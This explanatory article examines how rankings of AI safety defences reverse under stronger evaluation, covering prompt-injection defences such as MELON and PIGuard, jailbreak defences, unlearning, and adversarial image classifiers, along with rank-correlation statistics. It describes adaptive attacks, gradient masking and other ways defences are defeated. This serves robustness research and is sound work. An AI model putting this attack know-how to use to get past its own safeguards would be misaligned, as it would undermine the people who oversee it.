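# How often rankings of AI safety methods reverse under stronger evaluation

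## What is being ranked, and what makes an evaluation stronger

A safety method is any technique meant to make an AI model resist misuse or attack. Researchers usually compare safety methods by attacking each one and measuring the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. A lower ASR is better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two training methods, BCT and ACT, on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. From a fixed set of planted instructions, 27.6% succeeded against BCT and 39.3% against ACT. Training a separate attacker against each version of the model reversed the ranking, with an ASR of 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT.

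Someone who had seen only the first two numbers would have picked the method that held up worse. It can be hard to tell whether another ranking has reversed in the same way, partly because "a stronger evaluation" may mean several things, and partly because scores can fall a long way without the order changing.

### The methods and their scores

For more than a decade, researchers have trained image classifiers to withstand attackers who change an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. These classifiers are scored on robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits how much any single pixel may change, while under the ℓ2 norm it limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Unlike with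 ASR, higher is better.

Jailbreak defences aim to stop users from getting a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The usual score is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, often as judged by a second model. Shah and colleagues, for example, counted an attack on a request as successful if the judge scored the response to any of 40 attempts at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. They separately used a general knowledge test to measure how much the defence reduced the model's ability.

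Prompt injection defences guard against planted instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt. In an indirect one, the attacker hides them in a web page, email or database record that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The user still needs the task done, so a defence that blocks everything also fails. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three numbers: the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task, and the share of clean runs in which it does so. Defences can greatly reduce the share of tasks completed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), adding PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections, to the model Llama-3.3 70B reduced the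 share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 31%.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of unlearning as removing the influence of specific training data from a trained model while preserving performance on the rest. Evaluators score how much the model has forgotten, how much other knowledge it has kept and how robust the forgetting is, according to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). One test of robustness is a relearning attack, in which the evaluator briefly fine-tunes the model on related data to see whether the removed knowledge returns.

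### What the attacker may know and do

All of these scores depend on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what result would prove the defence wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same three headings in its taxonomy of attacks. Capabilities include the resources available to the attacker, such as the number of queries they can make to the model.

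A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who also see the model's probabilities from those who see only the final text.

An attacker's knowledge of how the defence works is separate from their access to the model. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker has this knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. Under this principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public except a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace.

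Attacks also differ in how far they respond to the defence. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs written beforehand. A generic attack is an automated search, such as a published algorithm with its default settings, that runs against the target but takes no account of its defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises for the particular defence, using knowledge of its design or feedback from it.

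Generic and adaptive attacks are hard to separate cleanly, because any search that queries a defended system gets some feedback from it. He and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if it watches the agent's behaviour and rewrites the injection accordingly. Carlini and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the evaluator should ask why existing attacks fail against this defence and then design one that succeeds. Adaptive attacks need not be white-box, and all six that He and colleagues ran were black-box. A white-box search can also be non-adaptive, because it can ignore the defence altogether.

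*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states in its rules for classifying studies that a test of one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can refine the attack over repeated attempts.

### Four ways to strengthen an evaluation

An evaluator can strengthen an evaluation by searching harder for attacks within the same threat model, giving the attacker more knowledge or access, widening the threat model, or measuring success better. Only harder search is certain to test the same claim more strictly. A claim of robustness under a threat model means that no attack within it succeeds more often than the stated rate, so each additional attack within the same limits could disprove the claim.

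The image classifiers show the logic most clearly. For each image x there is some smallest change that fools the classifier, of size r(x), and the true robust accuracy at limit ε is the share of images for which r(x) is greater than ε. (An image that the classifier already mislabels has an r(x) of zero.) Computing r(x) exactly is usually intractable. The evaluator uses d(x) instead, the smallest fooling change that the attacks managed to find, and d(x) can never be smaller than r(x). Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true figure, and more search can only bring it down:

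measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images where the search missed a fooling change

The order of two methods can change because the last term differs between them. If method A leads method B by 10 points, a harder search reverses their order once it finds over 10 points more hidden failures in A than in B. Methods that make attacks hard to find without removing them are the most likely to fall in the ranking. Carlini and colleagues give gradient masking as the typical example. The defence degrades the gradients that an attack follows but may not shrink the set of inputs that fool the classifier.

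A more thorough search does not always change a ranking. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 classifiers on the image collection CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under four norms each, and raised the search budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries. Six of the eight rankings stayed exactly the same, and the other two changed only slightly. The 4,000-query search was already strong, so the result does not show how rankings change when a strong test replaces a weak one.

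A harder search is guaranteed not to improve a method's score only if the earlier attacks stay in the pool, and evaluators sometimes break this condition. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, sometimes reports a lower attack success rate (ASR) for its adaptive search than for a static attack. This is partly because its rules forbid the search from returning any of the existing attacks it started from, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack worked.

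Giving the attacker more knowledge is a less clear-cut way to strengthen an evaluation. MELON is a prompt injection defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76% against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B without being told about this design, and 95% once the attacker had the full description. If MELON's threat model includes attackers who know the design, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires, then 95% is the relevant figure. If it covers only attackers who don't know the design, the 95% result falls outside what MELON claims to defend against.

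Giving the attacker more knowledge of some defences than others can also distort a ranking. Among the defences they attacked with this search, Nasr and colleagues describe briefing the attacker on the defence only for MELON. With the briefing, MELON falls from second to fourth among the seven add-on defences listed for that model, one point behind third.

Widening the threat model lets the attacker do things that the original one ruled out, such as making larger changes to an image or altering the model's weights, so it tests something other than the defence's original claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to be robust to changes of ℓ2 size 1.5 or less, an attack that uses another kind of change may be useful research but has not broken the defence.

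Rankings can also change with the size of the perturbation. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one classifier tested by Scionis and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another 58.9%, but at larger perturbations the second is more accurate. Both orders are correct for the perturbation sizes at which they were measured. Across the range of sizes they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by five ranks or more under the ℓ2 norm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, gives the general rule that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attack objectives.

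Whether a test falls within the threat model depends on what the developers claimed. A relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model to recover the knowledge, goes beyond the threat model if they claimed only that users could not get the knowledge out by asking. If they claimed that the knowledge was gone from the weights, the attack tests that claim directly.

Finally, the evaluator can keep the same attack but correct how success is counted. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that produced little but a repeated word after one unlearning procedure. Its scores on the standard metrics fell to nearly zero, which would normally indicate excellent forgetting. In other cases, the model revealed the sensitive information in different words, and the metrics still indicated success. Such a correction can raise or lower a score.

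It also matters whether an evaluation counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In a public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, no more than 2.4% of human submissions against MELON succeeded on any of six models. Yet at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, across several defences, where they compared people with the automated search. The swap between BCT and ACT also involves a change in counting, since the fixed-attack figures average four types of attack while the later ones take the best of eight tries on each example.

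### Collapse, tie and reversal

A collapse occurs when a stronger evaluation worsens the scores of most or all methods, whether or not their order changes. The figures below are invented ASRs for two methods, A and B, each tested on 200 cases, so a gap of one or two percentage points is noise.

| Outcome | A, weak test | B, weak test | A, strong test | B, strong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, order kept | 5% | 20% | 60% | 85% |
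| Collapse to a tie | 5% | 20% | 96% | 97% |
| Reversal | 5% | 20% | 70% | 45% |

A looks worse under the stronger evaluation in every row, but only in the last row would someone who chose A have done better with B. Where the order held, A is still the better choice, though a much poorer one than it first seemed. Where the two methods tied, the ranking no longer gives a reason to prefer either. Strictly, a reversal requires that A score better than B under one evaluation and worse under a stronger one, with both differences larger than noise.

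Published figures contain all three patterns. On Llama-3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues found that under stronger attacks the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1% to 61% against PIGuard and from 28% to 99% against Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, so PIGuard stayed ahead. ASR against MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injections, rose from 5% to 96%, which reduced its lead over Spotlighting from 23 points to about two test cases in 80. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a reversal on one type of web agent, where ASR rose from 15.9% to 80.6% against SnapGuard but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against DeAction.

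The requirement about noise excludes some cases that look like reversals. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against a self-reminder defence and 7.0% against spotlighting. An adaptive attacker succeeded 16.3% and 31.3% of the time, respectively. The paper presents this as a static test putting defences in the wrong order. But with 300 test prompts, the one-point difference was well within chance (p = 0.64), so it is more accurate to say the stronger test separated two methods that had been tied. Someone choosing from the static figures could still easily have picked spotlighting, which the adaptive attacker defeated nearly twice as often.

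Many papers report that an attack "broke" a defence, which is different from showing that a ranking reversed. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. This is strong evidence that the original scores were too good, but a reversal can only be shown by comparing two methods. The weaker and stronger evaluations must each test both methods on the same model and test cases, against attackers with the same knowledge and budget. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences.

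Averages do not supply the missing information. He et al. took the most successful attack on each defence for the small model Qwen3-4B and found that the mean ASR rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that rise may be due to the choice of cases, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable. Even if none of it is, a mean rise of 20 points is compatible with every row of the table.

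## Measuring whether two evaluations order methods differently

A stronger evaluation has changed a ranking only if some pair of methods swapped places. The evaluator first confirms that the two evaluations are comparable, then counts the swapped pairs and checks whether the same method still ranks first. Some swaps will be too small to distinguish from chance, and the evaluator has to exclude them.

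### Checking that the comparison is matched

The two evaluations must use the same methods, base model, tasks, attackers and judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded). The strong evaluation may have a larger attack budget than the weak one, but the increase must be equal for every method.

Unequal budgets can reverse a ranking on their own. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ranked attacks rather than defences, but unequal budgets can affect rankings of defences in the same way. Against the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rephrases a harmful request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32%. However, the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When the researchers limited both to five, the story attack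 succeeded on 66% of requests and the rephrasing attack on 16%. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack was scored as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was scored on a single response.

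How a paper combines attempts matters as much as how many it makes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three versions of ASR: the average over all attempts, the share of requests on which any of N attempts succeeds, and the share on which any of several attack variants succeeds.

Changing the judge can also overturn a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with both keyword matching and the model Qwen3-30B. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while Qwen3 applied written scoring criteria. Attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under Qwen3, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses to these attacks and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

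Using one judge throughout does not fully solve the problem, because a judge may make different mistakes on different methods. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the expected score depends on the judge's errors:

measured ASR = share of real successes the judge catches × true ASR + share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true ASR)

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured ASR is 46%. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second system, the measured ASR is 60%, which is 14 points higher even though the two systems are equally safe.

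Automated judges are likely to make uneven errors when comparing defences, since a defence can change the kind of text a model produces. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that these judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions typical of attack evaluations. The study did not cover the further changes that defences cause. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

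The success rate of one attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups that differed slightly, for example in chat template or numerical precision. Scores from two papers could differ by 14 percentage points even if the attack and defence were the same.

### Counting the pairs that swapped

Two methods form a discordant pair if the two evaluations put them in opposite orders, and a concordant pair if the order is the same. Among n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If no methods tie, Kendall's tau is:

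tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The share of method pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means one pair in ten changed order.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared how models rank when a user simply asks for harmful content with how they rank when six attack methods try hundreds of prompts per request. Across several model families, tau between the two rankings was 0.83, which means that about one pair of models in twelve changed order, ignoring ties.

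Many papers report Spearman's correlation instead. If d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two evaluations, and there are no ties, then:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation squares each method's rank difference d, which gives extra weight to methods that move a long way. It is often higher than tau on the same data (it was 0.94 in the comparison above), so one paper's Spearman figure isn't directly comparable to another's tau. Spearman's correlation also has no simple conversion into a share of discordant pairs.

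Neither the share of discordant pairs nor Kendall's tau shows whether the best method changed. If the top two of ten methods swap places, only one of the 45 pairs is discordant and tau is still 0.96, but someone who picked the winner of the weak evaluation has the method that ranks second under the stronger one.

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranked nine attacks under two definitions of risk, separately for each of 100 harmful behaviours. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 for the model Gemma 3 and 0.66 for Qwen 3.8. Despite its higher correlation, Qwen 3.8 had no top attack in common between the two rankings in 30% of cases, compared with 14% for Gemma 3. The top method under each evaluation is therefore worth reporting alongside tau, as is the gap between the two top methods under the stronger evaluation.

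### When an order reverses

Suppose that method A has an ASR of a under the weak evaluation and method B has a + m, so A leads by a margin of m. Under the strong evaluation, A's ASR rises by r(A) and B's by r(B). A is now the worse method if a + r(A) is greater than a + m + r(B), which simplifies to:

r(A) > r(B) + m

In Shah and colleagues' comparison, BCT's ASR was 11.7 points lower than ACT's under fixed attacks. Under the trained attackers, BCT's ASR rose by 29.8 points and ACT's fell by 2.3, which reversed their order. Given ACT's fall, any rise of more than 9.4 points in BCT's ASR would have been enough.

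Whether the leader is overtaken depends on how much more its ASR rises than its rivals' do, not on the average rise. If every method's ASR rises by 50 points, the order stays the same. The difference between these rises depends partly on how many failures the weak attacks missed in each method. The leader also has the most room to get worse, but this alone can only produce a tie, since no ASR can exceed 100%.

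### Adding attacks and rejecting candidates early

If the strong evaluation includes every attack from the weak one and counts a test case as a success when any attack works, a method's attack success rate (ASR) cannot fall, because every earlier success still counts.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested many variants of two types of attack on three models. Counting a success whenever any variant worked gave an attack success rate 18 to 33 points higher than that of the best single variant.

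This guarantee does not apply to the average success rate across attacks, which falls when the evaluator adds weak ones. It also holds only if the evaluator keeps the original results instead of rerunning the old attacks, because a model's responses vary and an attack that worked once may fail the next time.

Where the guarantee holds, an evaluator can sometimes reject a new method without running all the attacks. If the new method's ASR under the weak test is already higher than the incumbent's under the full test, its full-test ASR must also be higher than the incumbent's, because it can't be lower than its own weak-test ASR. Scionis and colleagues reject image classifiers this way after a third of the query budget.

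The rule can show that a candidate is worse than the incumbent, but not that it is better. Even if the candidate's ASR on the weak test is lower than the incumbent's on the full test, it may still rise when the candidate is fully tested.

### Noise, floors and ties

The true attack success rate can be above zero even when the measured ASR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the true rate. The bound is 6% after 0 successes in 50 cases and 1% after 0 in 300.

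Small scores above zero are also hard to rank. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 of 100 cases against one method and 6 of 100 against another. The second success rate is three times the first, but if the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Testing both methods on the same 100 cases allows a more sensitive comparison that uses only the cases where the results differ. Even in the most favourable arrangement, where the two successes against the first method are among the six against the second, p is 0.125. If the true success rates are 2% and 6%, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes roughly 375 separate cases per method.

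Tests of language models are often smaller than this. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found that commonly used datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. With 75 successes in 150 cases, the 95% interval for the true ASR runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues found that with fewer than 50 prompts, direct requests were worse at predicting how models ranked under strong attack, because many robust models scored exactly zero.

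Exact ties call for a corrected version of Kendall's tau, known as tau-b:

tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie in the first and second rankings. The eight attacks in the results from Nguyen and colleagues form 28 pairs. With results averaged over three models, changing the judge from keyword matching to Qwen3 reverses 20 pairs and leaves 7 in the same order. The remaining pair ties under keyword matching. Tau-b is therefore (7 − 20)/√(27 × 28), or −0.47.

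Tau-b and Spearman's correlation are both undefined if every method gets the same score in one evaluation. For this reason, *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* could calculate a correlation for only 1,243 of its 2,000 pairs of rankings on Qwen 3.8. So an average correlation may leave out many cases in which an evaluation could not separate the methods at all.

Tau-b corrects only for exact ties, so it treats a gap of one test case as a real difference. A more careful count divides the pairs of methods into those that kept their order, those that reversed, and those that are undecided because the gap in at least one evaluation is within noise.

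An evaluator can also show the uncertainty by giving an interval for each method's rank, usually computed with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new set of test cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, ranks the methods again, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of a method's ranks form its interval.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) showed that the bootstrap can fail when methods are nearly tied. The gap between two methods in the new samples varies around their gap in the original data, not around the true gap. If method A came out ahead of an equally good method by luck, it will also come out ahead in most of the new samples. Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer cases than the original test contained, which makes each sample noisier and near-ties easier to recognise.

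*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) instead builds simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs of methods. A method's best possible rank is one plus the number of methods that are clearly better. The intervals remain valid in large samples no matter how many methods tie, but they can be very wide when several of the rates are small, as attack success rates often are.

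### An example with five methods

Suppose an evaluator tests five methods on the same 200 cases, with the same base model and judge. The weak evaluation uses a static attack. The strong evaluation keeps the static attack's results and adds an adaptive attack with the same budget for every method.

| Method | Weak ASR | Weak rank | Strong ASR | Strong rank | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
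| A | 3% | 1 | 62% | 3 | 59 |
| B | 5% | 2 | 25% | 1 | 20 |
| C | 16% | 3 | 42% | 2 | 26 |
| D | 32% | 4 | 78% | 4 | 46 |
| E | 50% | 5 | 92% | 5 | 42 |

The five methods form ten pairs. A falls behind both B and C, and the other eight pairs keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and the discordant share is 20%. A moves by two ranks and B and C by one each, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1)/(5 × 24) = 0.7.

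The best method changes from A under the weak evaluation to B under the stronger one. Choosing A based on the weak evaluation would give an ASR 37 points higher than choosing B.

A's ASR rose by 59 points, which was enough to put A behind C but not D. A had led C by 13 points and C's ASR rose by 26, so the reversal condition for that pair was a rise of more than 39 points in A's ASR. A had led D by 29 points and D's ASR rose by 46, so reversing that pair would have taken a rise of more than 75.

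Under the weak evaluation, attacks succeeded in 6 cases against A and 10 against B, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.45), so that pair is undecided. All the other gaps are clearly larger than noise in both evaluations, even allowing for the number of comparisons. By the strict definition, one of the nine decided pairs, A and C, reverses. The weak evaluation gave no good reason to prefer A to B, so the evaluator should have tested both with the strong one before choosing.

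If B were already in use and had been through the full test, the evaluator could use its ASR of 25% to reject D and E after the weak test, and would need to run the adaptive attack only on A and C. The evidence against E is very strong. D is certain to do worse than B on these 200 cases, but the difference between 32% and 25% is small enough that it might not hold on a new set.

### Why there is no clean base rate

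Ideally, one would apply this procedure to every published comparison and report how often the order reversed, but this isn't possible, mainly because nobody has a full list of the comparisons that could have reversed.

Researchers choose which defences to attack again, and they may favour ones that look weak or are well known. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a check of whether an evaluation's attacks were strong enough, and found that the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. This is good evidence that the check can detect weak evaluations, but it does not show that the same proportion of all defences were weakly evaluated.

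*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) avoided part of this problem by reporting results for all 13 defences initially selected, whatever the outcome. It still could not test every defence published in the preceding years.

Counting all published defences is difficult too. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) started from 612,495 papers and ended with 40 defences whose public code its authors could get to work. It also notes that later work has shown more than 30 published defences to be ineffective. These are different sets of defences, so dividing 30 by 40 would not give a meaningful rate.

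A fixed group, such as all the defences at one conference, gives a clearer denominator. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a finding that seven of the nine defences without formal guarantees at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, obscured the gradients that attacks rely on. But this counts defences with a particular flaw and doesn't show how many pairs of defences changed order.

Failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones, since a failure may only mean that the attacker did not try hard enough. Athalye and Carlini (2018) gave a rare account of their failures in a talk. They had only partly broken one defence, Defense-GAN, and had not broken another, adversarial training, at all. They called for more papers that re-evaluate existing defences. Carlini points out in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* that researchers have little reason to re-evaluate their own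 defences, because no one requires strong attacks and the best possible outcome is a negative result.

Even when a study retests several defences, it often doesn't give them equal attack budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defence with older ones using the older defences' scores under the strongest known attacks, because the original scores may be wrong. This corrects the older scores but can leave the budgets unequal, since researchers may have spent years attacking an older defence and only weeks attacking the new one.

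Pooling the pairs from well-matched studies would also let a few large studies dominate the total, because a study of 20 methods contributes 190 pairs and a study of five contributes only 10. Pairs within a study are not independent either. If the top-ranked of 20 methods falls to last place and the others keep their order, this one change produces 19 discordant pairs.

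## Image classifiers: re-testing published defences

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies re-tested dozens of published image classifier defences. Several of those with the highest reported scores were less robust than standard adversarial training, an older method that trains the classifier on images an attacker has altered. The usual cause was gradient masking, which made the original attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. In a 2026 study of 30 classifiers, tripling the search effort hardly affected the ranking, but changing the type or size of the perturbation altered it substantially.

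### How masking makes an attack fail

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in many small steps, each of which tries to increase a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step is:

new image = clip(image + step size × sign of the gradient)

PGD uses the gradient to change each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the total change to the limit ε. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD changes the image in unhelpful directions or not at all, and the evaluator records the image as robust even though a change within ε would fool the classifier.

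In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can obscure the gradients that attacks use. Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others alter the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

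A classifier can also mask its gradients by being very confident. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss approaches zero, and the computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the classifier's internal scores by a large constant pushes p towards 1 without changing any of its decisions. This makes the classifier look more robust to PGD, although it is just as easy to fool.

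Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. A cross-entropy attack left it with a robust accuracy of 79.7%, while a broader set of attacks reduced this to 40.2%. Simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. Croce and Hein also proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

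DLR loss = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same constant scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the constant cancels out. Zero gradients still occur in newer work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports them in classifiers trained on voting data and traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

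Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking, such as black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, or an attack failing on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. Other researchers began to treat the list as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that it can't serve as one, because some defences mask their gradients without showing the listed signs.

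### Three rounds of re-testing

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine ICLR 2018 defences obscured their gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how masking can reverse a ranking. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, compared with 47% for standard adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attacked the combined defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and its robust accuracy fell to 30%. The developers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

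The original evaluation already contained one of the warning signs. Altered images made for a different model reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For three of them, the results allow a comparison with a similar model without the defence. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

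| Defence | Original evaluation | Stronger adaptive attack | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The first two defences fell below adversarial training alone, while the third ended up roughly level with the model it was supposed to improve.

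k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any one point is useless. The successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image at each step. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the image, and averaging over 40 random deletions was enough to defeat it.

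Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. (The later benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do this work.) Croce and Hein instead looked for a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE)
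- the same algorithm using the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest fooling change
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradients

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. A version that used slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. For the 49 classifiers without a random component, the drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

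AutoAttack is a generic attack, and one tailored to a specific defence can reduce robust accuracy much further. Against the k-Winners-Take-All defence, AutoAttack left one classifier with 18.5% robust accuracy, while a tailored attack reduced a different network's to almost zero.

### How many pairs changed order under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's largest group with the same dataset and threat model consists of 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers attacked at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Of the 300 possible pairs, 96 (32%) have the opposite order of robust accuracy under AutoAttack from the one in the original papers, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.36. In 79 of these 96 pairs, the classifiers differ by more than 1.5 percentage points in both sets of results, which is more than chance would usually produce with 10,000 test images.

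The table shows six of the 25, with each classifier's rank in brackets.

| Training method | Original paper | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% (1) | 71.4% (2) | 36.5% (17) |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one of two versions | 66.9% (2) | 69.6% (3) | 26.9% (22) |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% (3) | 61.7% (5) | 59.5% (1) |
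| Feature scattering | 60.6% (4) | 64.4% (4) | 36.6% (16) |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% (17) | 44.8% (19) | 44.0% (10) |
| Modified softmax loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% (24) | 89.5% (1) | 0.0% (25) |

The classifier with the best published score was 23 points less robust than the most robust one available. Sixteen classifiers had higher published scores than standard adversarial training, but seven of them scored below it under AutoAttack, five by more than 7 points.

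Those five classifiers account for 80 of the 96 discordant pairs. Without them, 16 of the remaining 190 pairs are discordant, and tau rises to 0.83. So the ranking was mostly sound, except that these five ranked far too high.

There is also direct evidence that these five defences mask their gradients. Against each one, PGD with the cross-entropy loss worked best with a step size of twice the perturbation limit, which usually weakens the attack. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as closer to an informed random search, and suggest that these defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods.

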